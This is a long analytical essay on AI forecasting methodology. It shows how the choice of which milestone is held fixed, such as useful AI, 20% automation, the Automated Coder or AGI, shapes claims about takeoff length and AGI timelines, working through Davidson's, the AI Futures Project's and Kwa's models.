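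Diagnosis corresponds to A, death to B, and survival to D. On the straight path, lowering the start threshold from 6 to 4 is equivalent to introducing screening. The takeoff begins a year earlier and lasts a year longer, but ends on the same date. A lenient definition of AGI lengthens a takeoff measured from AGI for the same reason that screened patients appear to survive longer.

Epidemiologists deal with the bias by avoiding the movable starting point. They compare death rates in screened and unscreened populations, or sometimes measure survival from the date a patient enters a randomised trial. A forecaster could similarly compare the dates of a fixed end milestone, or measure from today. Epidemiologists can also subtract the lead time. *Lead-Time Corrected Effect on Breast Cancer Survival in Germany* estimated how much extra survival time came from early detection and removed it from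 the figures for screened patients. The correction assumed that a tumour stays detectable but free of symptoms for an average of 3.7 years in women in their fifties and 3.9 years in women in their sixties.

The correction is harder for AI for two reasons. First, a takeoff's end milestone depends on a researcher's definition, while the date of death does not. Second, clinical studies can estimate how long tumours take to develop, but the time between two future AI milestones has to come from the forecast itself. On the straight path, any two thresholds 2 orders of magnitude apart are a year apart. On the accelerating path, the first doubling takes a year and the fifth takes three months, so a forecaster would need to know where both thresholds lie on the path before making the correction.

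## Checking which milestone a comparison holds fixed

Moving a milestone's threshold changes a forecast without changing the future it describes. When a forecaster compares two hypothetical futures, the futures themselves differ, but the forecaster still has to hold something fixed across both, and that choice can determine which one reaches AGI first.

Christiano's link between slow takeoff and earlier impacts comes from one such comparison. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, made a similar point at an effective altruism conference in London, and the LessWrong post *For every choice of AGI difficulty, conditioning on gradual take-off implies shorter timelines* explains the argument. The post replaces "slow" and "fast" with "gradual" and "sudden" because readers easily confuse a slow takeoff with a long timeline. The old words are also confusing because, when both takeoffs are drawn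 on the same graph, as Astral Codex Ten did, the slow one is higher at every point.

### Useful AI before AGI

In a gradual takeoff, AI systems become useful well before AGI. They automate some tasks and speed up others, including parts of AI research. Their usefulness attracts money, hardware and talented people, and the jobs they take over free more people to work on AI. All of this speeds up AI progress, which makes AI even more useful. In a sudden takeoff, AI isn't very useful until it crosses some threshold. Research continues at its old pace until then, so AGI takes longer to reach, even if it is equally hard to build.

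Rob Kirk, whom the post credits with the idea, pictures this as the area under a curve. The curve shows the speed of AI research, and the area under it is the amount of research people and machines have completed. AGI of a given difficulty requires the same area in both worlds, so the world with the lower curve reaches AGI later.

Suppose AGI needs 20 years of research at today's speed, and that in both worlds research doubles in speed once AI is good enough to help. In the sudden world, this happens after 18 years, and the remaining 2 years' worth of research takes one year, so AGI arrives after 19 years. In the gradual world, it happens after 10 years, and the remaining 10 years' worth takes five, so AGI arrives after 15. If takeoff runs from useful AI to AGI, it lasts one year in the sudden world and five in the gradual one, yet the gradual world gets AGI four years sooner.

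Here useful AI actually arrives eight years earlier and speeds up everything that follows. Lowering the start threshold on a single path would instead lengthen the takeoff without changing the date of AGI.

Someone can also accept the argument and expect a gradual takeoff and a late AGI, as the post acknowledges. People who expect both probably think each improvement in AI is hard. Others expect AGI soon and suddenly, because they think the capability needed for explosive growth is low enough for AI to reach before businesses have had time to use earlier systems.

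Suppose one forecaster thinks useful AI needs 40 years of research and AGI needs 60. With the same doubling of speed, she expects AGI in 50 years, after a 10-year takeoff. A colleague thinks useful AI needs 4 years of research and AGI needs 5, so he expects AGI in four and a half years, after a six-month takeoff. Both can accept the post's argument. If AI became useful only after 58 of her 60 years of research, she would expect a one-year takeoff and AGI in 59 years, nine years later than she forecasts now. But a survey of the two would find that short timelines go with fast takeoff, because they disagree about difficulty.

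### Two starting assumptions

One commenter on the post objected that fixing the difficulty of AGI isn't enough. You also have to assume some dates before you can work out how much feedback from useful AI changes the date of AGI, and the commenter showed that two ways of choosing them give opposite answers. Let Y be the number of years until the sudden world gets AGI, and take Y = 20 as an example.

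The comparison starts with AGI Y years away in both worlds. The gradual world gets AI half as difficult as AGI earlier than the sudden world does. That AI speeds up research and brings AGI forward, to 0.5Y in the commenter's example. If Y is 20, the gradual world gets AGI in 10 years and the sudden world in 20.

If AI half as difficult as AGI instead arrives at Y in both worlds, then without feedback AGI arrives at Y in the sudden world and at 1.5Y in the gradual world. But the gradual world also gets easier systems sooner, such as AI a quarter as difficult as AGI, and these speed up research. To account for this, the commenter moves the half-as-difficult AI from Y to 0.5Y and AGI from 1.5Y to 1.25Y in the gradual world. With Y at 20 years, the gradual world gets AGI in 25 years, five years after the sudden world.

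The figures of 25 and 20 years have a flaw. The feedback brings the half-as-difficult AI forward by 10 years but AGI by only 5, so the gap between them is 15 years, compared with 10 years without feedback. If AI speeds up research, the gap should get shorter. Even if it stayed at 10 years, AGI would arrive in year 20, the same year as in the sudden world.

The commenter's result holds if the feedback is weaker. If feedback brings the half-as-difficult AI forward from year 20 to year 17 and shortens the remaining time to AGI from 10 years to 8, AGI arrives in 25 years, as the commenter said. In this comparison, the gradual world would reach AGI 10 years later than the other world without feedback, so it gets there first only if feedback saves more than 10 years. In the comparison that puts AGI at Y in both worlds before counting feedback, any feedback makes the gradual world get there first.

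The example with 20 years of research shows more directly how one mechanism can produce both positive and negative correlations. In all three worlds, research doubles in speed once AI is useful.

| World | Research needed for useful AI | Research needed for AGI | Useful AI arrives | AGI arrives | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | 18 | 20 | 18 | 19 | 1 |
| Gradual, same research needed for AGI | 10 | 20 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
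| Gradual, same research needed for useful AI | 18 | 28 | 18 | 23 | 5 |

Both gradual worlds have a five-year takeoff, but AGI arrives four years earlier than in the sudden world in one and four years later in the other. A longer takeoff requires more research between useful AI and AGI, either because useful AI needs less research or because AGI needs more. In both cases, the feedback allows 10 years of research to be done in 5, so it doesn't determine which milestone moved.

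One could fairly reply that AGI is more difficult in the last row, so the row breaks the post's condition. That is true if "difficulty" means the amount of research AGI needs. Two worlds with the same difficulty in this sense and the same pace of research would reach AGI at the same time if there were no feedback, and the post's claim follows. But "difficulty" could also mean how demanding AGI's tasks are, and two worlds could match on that while needing different amounts of research. The first meaning seems more natural, and under it the last row doesn't contradict the claim, but the post doesn't specify which meaning it uses.

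Some forecasters have good reason to hold the date of useful AI fixed instead. Someone who can already see AI speeding up research knows roughly when useful AI arrived, but not when AGI will. If she then learns that takeoff will be more gradual than she expected, she must conclude that AGI is further off than she thought.

### Other objections to the claim

The post's original title was "Gradual take-off implies shorter timelines", and its summary included the condition "all else being equal". A commenter called the title very misleading, because one person can coherently expect an explosive takeoff next week while another expects a gradual one between 2150 and 2200. The author changed the title.

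The same commenter doubted that "all else being equal" has a clear meaning here. Two worlds with different takeoffs will differ in many ways, and it isn't obvious whether to hold equal total research effort, human research effort, or the criteria by which people allocate resources. In the example, if total research effort per year is the same in both worlds, AI adds nothing to it, and both worlds reach AGI in 20 years. Holding only human effort equal counts the work that AI does itself but not the extra researchers it attracts. The gradual world gets the full benefit only if investors and companies follow the same rules in both worlds, because then they spend more on AI when it becomes useful. The commenter preferred "holding AGI difficulty fixed", which is an improvement but doesn't settle which of these to hold equal.

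Stefan Schubert offered a counterexample in which a sudden takeoff gives us AGI tomorrow. A gradual takeoff couldn't produce AGI that soon, so gradual takeoff doesn't imply shorter timelines in this case. The reply was that the two scenarios assume different levels of difficulty, because if AGI can arrive tomorrow, we already know enough to build it today, and in the gradual scenario we don't. The commenter with the two starting assumptions thought the comparison might be indeterminate, because there is no gradual takeoff to compare with.

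That seems right. Under Christiano's definition, a gradual takeoff that hasn't begun needs about four years, because it must include a four-year doubling of world output, while a sudden one has no minimum length. The opposite problem arises when AI is very hard to improve. The author conceded that a sudden takeoff can't happen then, so the gradual one comes sooner only in the sense that the sudden one never comes. "For every choice of AGI difficulty" should therefore be "for every difficulty at which both kinds of takeoff are possible".

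Another objection is that investors in the sudden world may already spend as much on AI as researchers can usefully absorb. If so, the extra money that useful AI attracts won't shorten the gradual timeline. AI could still shorten it by doing research itself. If AI labour also ran into a limit, perhaps because there wasn't enough hardware for experiments, the two timelines would be equally long. That would refute the claim that the gradual timeline is shorter, but it wouldn't show that it is longer.

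One commenter questioned the link between research and economic output, which matters because Christiano defines takeoff by output. Businesses need time to learn to use AI, and a company whose models are improving very quickly may not bother to sell one that it will soon replace. Very fast research could then have little economic effect before AGI, which would be a sudden takeoff under Christiano's definition. The LessWrong post also gives a version of the definition in which AI capabilities double instead of world output. That version avoids the problem but requires a scale on which doubling capability is meaningful.

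The most damaging objection is that the claim has little content. A commenter proposed rewording it as "for any choice of AI difficulty, faster pre-takeoff growth rates imply shorter timelines", and called this version literally and obviously true. Someone agreed that the reworded version was almost trivial, and replied that the original sounds deeper only because it switches between a trivial meaning and a substantive one that may not be generally true.

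This charge is mostly correct. The area picture is arithmetic, because if AGI needs a fixed amount of research, doing more each year gets there sooner. It assumes the substantive claims, which are empirical: that useful AI speeds up research by a worthwhile amount before AGI, and that gradual takeoffs are gradual because useful AI comes early rather than because AGI comes late.

### Davidson's version

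Davidson makes a similar claim: "Holding AGI difficulty fixed, slower takeoff → earlier AGI timelines". He presents it as something to believe even if you don't accept his compute-based framework, but the framework defines its terms. Difficulty is the effective compute needed to train AGI, and his best guess is 10^36 operations with 2020 algorithms. Open Philanthropy gives his approximation for the length of takeoff as the distance from 20% AI (his start milestone) to AGI, divided by the average growth rate of effective compute. If AGI stays at 10^36, a longer distance means that 20% AI needs less compute, so it arrives earlier and starts speeding up research earlier.

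When Davidson experimented with his model, making takeoff two years shorter delayed AGI by three years. Takeoff begins at 20% AI, so that milestone must come five years later, though he doesn't give this figure. Each year taken off the takeoff therefore delays AGI by a year and a half and 20% AI by two and a half years.

Many people find it backwards that a smaller gap delays AGI. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a review of Davidson's report, says this "counter-intuitiveness" "rears its head repeatedly" and recommends pointing it out wherever it might come up, for example in comparisons between more and less aggressive scenarios. Someone who wants an aggressive scenario will naturally lower the compute needed for AGI and also shrink the gap, but the lower requirement brings AGI forward while the smaller gap pushes it back.

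The reviewer also wanted Davidson to separate two kinds of sensitivity test. The first changes one input while holding the others fixed, and averages the result over the values the others might take. The second measures the correlation between an input and the date of AGI across all the simulated futures, where the other inputs vary too. Davidson's fixed-difficulty claim is of the first kind. It isn't enough to predict the results of the second, because the simulated futures also differ in how difficult AGI is, and he finds that easier AGI goes with faster takeoff.

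In the same model, the correlation has the opposite sign if we hold 20% AI fixed instead of AGI. Davidson's best guess is that 20% AI needs 10^32 operations. A critic of the model considered a scenario where this is still true, but a clever trick then takes AI almost all the way to AGI without more compute. The trick might resemble chain of thought, in which a language model writes out its reasoning step by step. This lowers the compute needed for AGI from 10^36 operations to about 10^32. In the model, takeoff then lasts just over nine months, and AGI arrives a little over a year earlier than it does with the 10^36 requirement.

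Even this understates the effect, because in Davidson's code the change also makes tasks below the 20% level harder to automate, which delays the first surge of investment by three years. When the critic rewrote the code to leave those tasks unchanged, AGI arrived 3.4 years earlier and takeoff was about as short.

### Causes that slow takeoff and delay AGI

The same critic had a more general objection. In the model, widening the gap and changing nothing else brings AGI forward. This would hold in the world only if whatever slows takeoff had no effect on the other things that determine when AGI arrives. The critic therefore requires the causes of slower takeoff to be independent of the causes of later AGI, once the compute needed for AGI is fixed. Davidson doesn't argue that they are.

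The simple example shows how a shared cause could reverse the sign of the correlation. In the gradual world, AGI needs 20 years of research, useful AI needs 10, and research then doubles in speed. Suppose instead that bottlenecks limit the speedup to 25%, because AI can do only parts of a researcher's job and people still have to do the rest. The last 10 years of research now take 8 years instead of 5. AGI is as difficult as before, but takeoff lasts three years longer and AGI arrives in 18 years instead of 15.

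The critic's counterexample in Davidson's model follows the same logic and changes three settings. It raises the ratio between the compute needed for AGI and for 20% AI from 10^4 to 10^7. It lowers a parameter for how easily one kind of research labour substitutes for another from −0.5 to −1.25, so automating some tasks does less to relieve a shortage of human work on the others. It also removes AI developers' ability to make up for a smaller training run by using more compute when the system runs. The critic argues that if AI is expensive to fit into real work, there may be demand only for systems that are cheap to run. With these settings, and the compute needed for AGI left at 10^36, takeoff is slower and AGI arrives later.

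How much this proves depends largely on the trade-off. Davidson thinks using spare computation to boost weaker systems could easily shorten timelines by about five years if AGI needs 10^36 operations, so removing the trade-off might account for much of the delay by itself. Davidson's reviewer thought the case for the trade-off was strong enough to include it in the model by default. It also isn't clear why bottlenecks in the wider economy would remove the trade-off from AI research, where a company can run an expensive system for its own benefit without finding a customer.

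A rough version of the claim also doesn't require full independence. In the simple example, the sudden world reaches AGI in 19 years. The gradual world still gets there in 18 if bottlenecks cut its speed-up from 100% to 25%, and it loses its lead only when the speed-up falls below about 11%. Someone who thinks slow takeoff and weak feedback are loosely connected can still expect gradual takeoff to bring AGI sooner. But they would need a separate argument about how strong the connection is, because running the model with one input changed at a time doesn't show that.

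The critic also describes a future in which easy tasks are simple to automate but a shortage of good data delays the rest. Investors lose interest, and AGI arrives late even though it needs no more computation than expected. Davidson could answer that AGI is more difficult in that future because building it also requires data. This saves the claim by widening the meaning of "difficulty". If difficulty included everything that might delay AGI, the claim would again have the trivial reading that the LessWrong commenters complained about.

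### Writing the claim so that it says what is fixed

A clear version of the claim specifies both what stays the same in the two futures and what changes to make takeoff longer or shorter. "Holding AGI difficulty fixed" specifies only the first. Takeoff can be longer because useful AI takes less research to reach, because bottlenecks weaken the feedback, or because research is slower throughout. AGI of the same difficulty arrives earlier in the first case and later in the other two.

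| Loose claim | What the argument or model supports |
|---|---|
| Gradual takeoff implies shorter timelines. | If AGI needs the same amount of research in two worlds, and research starts at the same speed and speeds up by the same factor once AI is useful, the world where useful AI needs less research gets AGI sooner. |
| Slower takeoff means earlier AGI. | In Davidson's model, with AGI at 10^36 operations and the other inputs unchanged, narrowing the gap until takeoff is two years shorter delays AGI by about three years. |
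| Faster takeoff means earlier AGI. | In the same model, with 20% AI at 10^32 operations, lowering the compute needed for AGI makes takeoff shorter and brings AGI forward. |
| Short timelines go with fast takeoff. | Forecasters who think AGI needs less compute tend to expect it sooner, and to expect a shorter takeoff. |

The last row would need data from actual forecasters, while the others need only a calculation. All the rows use the date of AGI as the timeline. If the timeline ended at useful AI instead, then in the table of three worlds, useful AI would arrive eight years earlier in one gradual world than in the sudden one, and at the same time in the other gradual world as in the sudden one.

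Any such calculation is worth redoing with the other milestone held fixed. If the sign of the result changes, every statement of the claim, including the headline, should specify which milestone is held fixed.

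## Finding the milestones built into a forecasting model's parameters

Holding the other milestone fixed is easy in an example with three worlds but takes more care in a forecasting model, where the user changes inputs such as the compute needed for AGI and the milestones move as a result. The modeller's choice of inputs determines which milestone moves.

A modeller can set a pair of thresholds by choosing the start and the distance between them, or the end and the distance. If a user increases only the distance, the end milestone moves later in the first case and the start milestone moves earlier in the second.

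Davidson's 2023 model is of the second kind. Its inputs are the requirement for 100% automation, which he puts at 10^36 operations as a best guess, and the effective FLOP gap, which he puts at 10^4 (a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation). Widening the gap alone therefore lowers the requirement for 20% AI while keeping AGI difficulty fixed, as his claim about slower takeoff requires.

### The thresholds in Davidson's code

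The model needs a threshold for every share of tasks, and Davidson's code calculates them all from the 100% requirement and the gap. It divides the 100% requirement by a power of u, the seventh root of the gap. With a gap of 10^4, u is about 3.7. The table gives the rule, its results with Davidson's best guesses, and its results after a change that the critic of his fixed-difficulty claim tried.

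| Share of tasks | Rule | 100% at 10^36, gap 10^4 | 100% at 10^39, gap 10^7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | requirement | 10^36 | 10^39 |
| 50% | requirement / u^4 | 10^33.7 | 10^35 |
| 20% | requirement / u^7 | 10^32 | 10^32 |
| 10% | requirement / u^8.5 | 10^31.1 | 10^30.5 |
| 5% | requirement / u^9.5 | 10^30.6 | 10^29.5 |
| 0% | requirement / u^10.5 | 10^30 | 10^28.5 |

The model interpolates all the other shares linearly between these points on a logarithmic scale. The most important of these interpolated shares is 6%, because Davidson assumes that investors recognize AI's economic potential at that point and start spending much more on it.

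The critic imagined someone who expects language models to be enough to automate the first 20% of tasks, and who then comes to believe that the hardest tasks also need large runs of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Such runs can take a great deal of computation. AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, took roughly 10,000 times as much computation to train as GPT-1, an early language model of about the same size. This person has changed their mind only about the hardest tasks, so the critic raised the 100% requirement from 10^36 to 10^39 and the gap from 10^4 to 10^7, which leaves 20% AI at 10^32.

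In the model, 6% automation then arrives about 2.5 years sooner, and so does the surge of investment. This is because, as the table shows, every threshold below 20% is a fixed number of u's below the 20% threshold. Since u has grown from 3.7 to 10, the requirement for 6% automation falls by a factor of nearly ten.

The effect can persist even when a change makes 20% AI harder to reach. Starting from Kokotajlo's guesses for Davidson's inputs, the critic raised the 100% requirement from 3 × 10^29 to 10^33 and the gap from 100 to 100,000. This roughly triples the 20% requirement but cuts the 6% requirement to about a third, and investors still wake up sooner.

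### The rewritten code and Davidson's reply

In the critic's rewritten code, the thresholds for easier tasks depend only on the 20% threshold. Automating 10% of tasks takes 13.9% as much effective compute as automating 20%, automating 5% takes 3.7% as much, and automating the very first tasks takes 1%. With Davidson's best-guess parameters, these fractions exactly reproduce his thresholds. The 50% threshold becomes a weighted average of the 20% threshold, with a weight of 99.5%, and the 100% threshold, with a weight of 0.5%.

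With this code, raising the 100% requirement to 10^39 and the gap to 10^7 does not move the 6% and 20% milestones. Takeoff lasts 11 years, compared with about 8.6 years in Davidson's original code with the same inputs.

The easy tasks account for only part of those extra 2.4 years. After the change, the rewritten rule puts 50% automation at about 5 × 10^36 operations, while Davidson's rule puts it at 10^35. Reaching the middle of the takeoff therefore takes about 50 times as many operations in the critic's version, and AI helps less with its own development until late in the takeoff. The two versions also start the takeoff at different times. Davidson's code brings 20% AI forward, even though its requirement is unchanged, because the extra investment arrives earlier. Separating these effects would require running the critic's rule for the easy tasks together with Davidson's rule for 50%.

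Davidson replied to the critic that if tasks are more bunched above 20%, then, other things equal, we should expect them to be more bunched below 20% too. The critic accepts this as a drawback of the rewritten code, in which changing the gap does not affect the distance from 10% to 20%. But the critic adds that the gap is presumably a separate input because tasks might be bunched differently in different places.

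Each is right about a different kind of evidence. Someone who learns that cognitive tasks in general are more alike than they thought should follow Davidson and compress the whole scale. If they learn instead that the last tasks need reinforcement learning, they should leave the easy tasks where they are on the scale, which Davidson's inputs don't allow.

Davidson's own opinion doesn't fit his code either. He expects the distance from about 1% to 20% to be at least roughly as big as the distance from 20% to 100%. In the code, the distance from 0% to 20% is 3.5 u's and the distance from 20% to 100% is 7, whatever inputs the user sets. In the clever-trick scenario, AGI arrives 3.4 years earlier in the critic's code, but only a little over two years earlier once the distance to 20% matches Davidson's opinion.

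A user of the original code can still choose which milestone to hold fixed, but has to change both inputs together. The next table, derived from the rule, shows what happens when the gap widens tenfold.

| Milestone held fixed | 100% requirement | 20% requirement | 6% requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% automation | No change | 10 times lower | 21 times lower |
| 20% automation | 10 times higher | No change | 2.1 times lower |
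| 6% automation | 21 times higher | 2.1 times higher | No change |

Each of the three rows widens the range that takeoff covers in a different way, and only the 100% automation row can be produced by moving one slider. The 6% row suits someone who has already seen AI investment surge and so feels sure when the wake-up happened.

### Where the Automated Coder sits in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model also runs on effective compute, but its developers place the start of takeoff rather than the end. The Automated Coder (AC) arrives when effective compute reaches a threshold, which the developers can't observe in advance and so estimate from something they can measure. The original version used METR's time horizon, which measures how long a coding task would take a skilled person before an AI fails at it too often. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two alternatives to the time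 horizon.

- With the time horizon, a forecaster decides how long a task an AC must complete with 80% reliability. The model converts the trend of horizons over calendar time into a trend over effective compute, and extends it until the horizon is long enough.
- With coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work because of AI, a forecaster doesn't set the AC threshold directly. They estimate today's uplift and how quickly it is growing, and these pin down a curve for the share of coding that AI can do. The AC threshold is the point where AI can do all of it.
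- With revenue, a forecaster decides how much the leading AI developer would be earning at the moment AC arrives. Annual revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score, and the model extends that relationship.

The developers give uplift the most weight, because they think it is clearer what uplift an AC implies than what horizon or revenue it implies. Kokotajlo has asked whether a one-month horizon is enough for AC or whether it takes 100 years. With horizons doubling every four months, the answer is worth about three and a half years:

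| Measure | Assumed rate of growth | Change in the requirement for AC | Delay to AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon | Doubles every 4 months | 1 year to 3 years | 6 months |
| 80% time horizon | Doubles every 4 months | 1 month to 100 years | 41 months |
| Coding uplift, minus 1 | Doubles every 5 months | 20x to 32x | 3.5 months |
| Revenue | 15 index points a year | Tripled | 6 months |

The uplift values in the table are Kokotajlo's guess and the median in the full model. He puts today's uplift at 2x. If we subtract 1 from the uplift, as the AI Futures Project does for its simplest extrapolation, the result has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts AC in the spring of 2028.

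A reader of the August update objected to this conversion, arguing that however much AI speeds up human coders, the speed-up doesn't show that AI could manage without them. The objection has some merit. If people still do every task that AI can't, and AI does its own tasks almost instantly, a 20-fold uplift means that AI does 95% of the work. The project would still stop without the human coders, who do the other 5%. The developers' full model avoids this problem by requiring AI to do all the coding, and their 32x figure results from that requirement. Kokotajlo adjusted it to 20x for the simple version, partly because AI can also do some tasks inefficiently.

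The three methods gave similar AC dates, which makes Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But the methods aren't completely independent. The same three people chose the parameters for all of them, and they acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland had also seen results from the simple uplift model before he set his own uplift parameters.

### What a higher AC threshold does to takeoff

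If a forecaster raises the AC threshold and changes nothing else, the AC date moves later because effective compute has to grow further and grows more slowly. Growth slows because the curve for the share of coding that AI can do has to match today's uplift and reach 100% at the AC threshold. A higher threshold stretches this curve, so at every level of effective compute between today's and the threshold, AI does less coding and speeds up research less.

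The stage after AC ends at the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). According to the AI Futures Project, the stage's length depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI's research taste is when AC arrives, and how quickly that taste improves. Taste improves with effective compute, and the forecaster sets the taste of an AI that has just reached AC as an input. If the forecaster raises the AC threshold without changing that input, each level of taste also requires more effective compute, so the gap in effective compute between AC and SAR stays the same.

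But taste might instead depend on effective compute alone, whatever AI can do as a coder. The higher threshold would then give AI more time to develop taste before AC arrived, and less would remain to be done afterwards. For example, say that effective compute grows tenfold a year, that AC is 2 orders of magnitude above today's level, and that SAR is 3 above. AC arrives after two years and SAR a year later. If the AC threshold rises to 2.5, the results are:

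| Assumption | AC arrives | SAR arrives | AC to SAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original thresholds | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Taste tied to AC | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Taste tied to effective compute | 2.5 | 3 | 0.5 |

Under the last assumption, the gap would close completely if the AC threshold rose past 3, because a SAR must also qualify as an AC. To represent this assumption in the model, a user has to raise the input for taste at AC by the right amount whenever they raise the threshold. Otherwise they get the result in the row with taste tied to AC, whether or not they believe that assumption.

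### Kokotajlo's revision

Kokotajlo faced this choice in the other direction early in 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him enough that he cut his requirement for AC from an 80% horizon of three years to one year. His median for AC moved about a year and a half earlier. If only the start threshold had moved, his takeoff should have lengthened by the same amount, roughly doubling the year and a half he had expected in December between AC and superintelligence.

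The AI Futures Project reports that its medians for TED-AI, its closest equivalent to AGI, also moved about 1.5 years earlier. The time from AC to TED-AI barely changed, as happens in the model when taste is tied to AC.

The case is a weaker test than it looks, because Kokotajlo changed several things at once. Lowering the required horizon from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings. That is six months at his new estimate of four months per doubling, or nearly nine at his old estimate of 5.5. At those rates, the cut accounts for a third to a half of the change in his AC date. The true share is probably smaller, because he expects doublings to get faster as horizons lengthen, and he removed the last ones. The rest of the change came mainly from the new doubling time, a new version of METR's test and the results of newer AI models.

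Those other changes also act through the start threshold, because the model uses the horizon only to set the effective compute needed for AC. A horizon that grows faster reaches the requirement with less effective compute. Nearly everything Kokotajlo changed therefore lowered the start threshold, and because taste is tied to AC, the later milestones' thresholds fell too. He also changed his takeoff parameters to make takeoff slightly faster, but a shift of "about 1.5 years" is too rough a figure to show that.

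If an AI can replace a company's coders once it can handle one-year tasks, rather than three-year ones, then the first AC will be a weaker system than Kokotajlo used to think. A weaker system would presumably have worse research taste and so further to go, which means his estimate of taste at AC arguably should have come down too. He might answer that Opus 4.6 was better than its horizon suggested in every respect, including taste. Later evidence mildly supports him. Brendan Halstead, another of the model's developers, cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at research taste on tasks with checkable answers. Halstead counts this as a reason to expect AC sooner as well, since coding ability and research taste seem to advance together.

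AC meant the same thing in December and in the spring, but Kokotajlo changed his opinion about how much effective compute it takes. The developers have changed definitions at other times. Their earlier coding milestone, the superhuman coder, had to match a project whose coders were all as good as its best one, each working 30 times faster and copied 30 times. AC can be much less efficient, so replacing the superhuman coder with AC moves the start of takeoff earlier in any given future. Their old definition of SAR also required 30 times the speed and 30 times the numbers, but the current one doesn't.

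A milestone's date can also depend on cost. Someone asked the developers about a world where the Automated Coder (AC) arrives in 2031 but nobody can afford to deploy it until 2035. One of them replied that the definition includes efficiency, so in that world AC arrives in 2035, and the 2031 system is only a very expensive imitation. A forecaster who counted the 2031 system as AC would report a takeoff that starts four years earlier.

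### A pace assumption inside the threshold

Kokotajlo and Lifland also disagree about what horizon AC requires. In an account published by the AI Futures Project, Lifland attributes part of the difference to an argument of Kokotajlo's that Lifland doesn't feel he fully understands. As Lifland describes the argument, an AC only needs to handle tasks long enough for it to reach "escape velocity", where its horizon grows so quickly that it always exceeds the length of the tasks the AC faces.

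If this is right, the AC requirement depends on how fast AI improves after AC. Someone who expects rapid improvement should set a lower requirement, and will get both an earlier AC date and a faster takeoff. A user who changed only the post-AC parameters to reflect this expectation would miss its effect on the AC date.

Their disagreement about takeoff itself comes mostly from a different input, the rate at which research taste improves with effective compute. Kokotajlo's median is 3, and Lifland raised his from 2.1 to 2.3 in August. The number of orders of magnitude of effective compute needed to get from one level of taste to another is inversely proportional to this rate, so Kokotajlo's AI needs 23% fewer than Lifland's for the same improvement. This input changes the length of takeoff but not the AC date, so it doesn't link the two.

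### A finish line that AI never reaches

Thomas Kwa's simpler model, which METR published in February 2026, raises a different problem: it has no natural end milestone. Kwa tracks f, the fraction of AI research and development that AI automates, and assumes that it follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve:

f / (1 − f) = (E / H)^v

Here E is effective compute, H is the level of E at which AI automates half the work, and v measures how quickly more effective compute leads to more automation. Kwa draws 1/v from a range of 1.5 to 4.2. As E grows, f approaches 100% but never reaches it. Kwa chose this as a conservative assumption, and it is also somewhat intuitive, because each further unit of capability automates a constant share of the remaining work.

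Someone who wants a date therefore has to choose a threshold. Kwa's headline uses 99%, which AI reaches in 2032 in his median simulation. Raising the threshold to 99.9% increases the left-hand side of the equation from 99 to 999, about a factor of ten. The effective compute needed grows by that factor to the power 1/v, so if 1/v is 3, reaching 99.9% takes about 1,000 times as much effective compute as reaching 99%.

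Kwa assumes that in early 2026 software efficiency is growing fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute is growing 13-fold a year. At that rate, a thousandfold increase takes ln(1,000)/ln(13), or about 2.7 years.

| 1/v | Extra effective compute, 99% to 99.9% | Time at 13-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 32 times | 1.4 years |
| 3 | 1,000 times | 2.7 years |
| 4.2 | 16,000 times | 3.8 years |

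The time will be shorter if automated research makes software improve faster than fivefold a year. With computing power still growing 2.6-fold a year, software would have to improve about 12-fold a year to cut the 2.7 years to two. Kwa's model makes this less likely than its growth in research output suggests. Output rises by a factor of several hundred or more by 2035, but new improvements also get harder to find, and software grows a little slower than exponentially in his sample runs. He also assumes that growth in computing power slows to about twofold a year around 2030, before most of his simulations reach 99%. If computing power grows twofold a year and software fivefold, the step to 99.9% takes three years. A headline forecast based on 99.9% would have fallen in the mid-2030s.

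The finish line also changes the length of takeoff. If takeoff starts when AI automates 20% of AI research, 1/v is 3 and effective compute grows 13-fold a year, takeoff lasts 7.0 years with a finish line of 99% and 9.7 years with one of 99.9%. If the finish line stays at 99% but 1/v rises to 4.2, the value for the slowest automation in Kwa's range, takeoff lasts 9.8 years. Moving the finish line by less than one percentage point therefore lengthens takeoff almost as much as replacing a middling assumption about how fast automation proceeds with the slowest one Kwa allows.

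Too little happens in those 2.7 years to justify counting them as part of the takeoff. People do a tenth as much of the work at 99.9% automation as at 99%, which in Kwa's model multiplies their effective labour by ten. But he assumes strong diminishing returns to labour, so this multiplies research output by only about 1.2 to 2.2. Computing power and software matter more by then, and they would be growing whichever endpoint he had chosen.

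### The curve that stops at 105%

The AI Futures Project uses the same kind of curve for the share of coding that AI can do, but with a ceiling of 105% instead of 100%. The extra 5% makes the curve cross 100% at a definite level of effective compute, so that there is a moment when AI can do every coding task, but it has no physical meaning. With a ceiling of exactly 100%, people would always do some important coding tasks better than AI, which the AI Futures Project considers unrealistic. The 105% seems somewhat arbitrary to Kwa.

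A small change in this number matters a good deal. If we keep Kwa's steepness, with 1/v at 3, and 13-fold growth, and change only the ceiling, we get these times in years:

| Ceiling | 20% to 99% | 99% to 100% | 20% to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.0 | Never | Never |
| 101% | 6.2 | 0.8 | 7.0 |
| 105% | 5.0 | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| 110% | 4.3 | 0.1 | 4.5 |

With a ceiling of 105%, the last percentage point takes less than three months. Present evidence won't settle the disagreement over the ceiling. In the same table, the climb from 20% to 50% takes 1.62 years with a ceiling of 100% and 1.58 years with a ceiling of 105%, a difference of about two weeks. Nobody could detect a difference that small, because Kwa's own estimate of how much of AI research was automated in January 2026 runs from 25% to 50%. The choice of ceiling has to rest on an argument about whether people will always be better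 at something.

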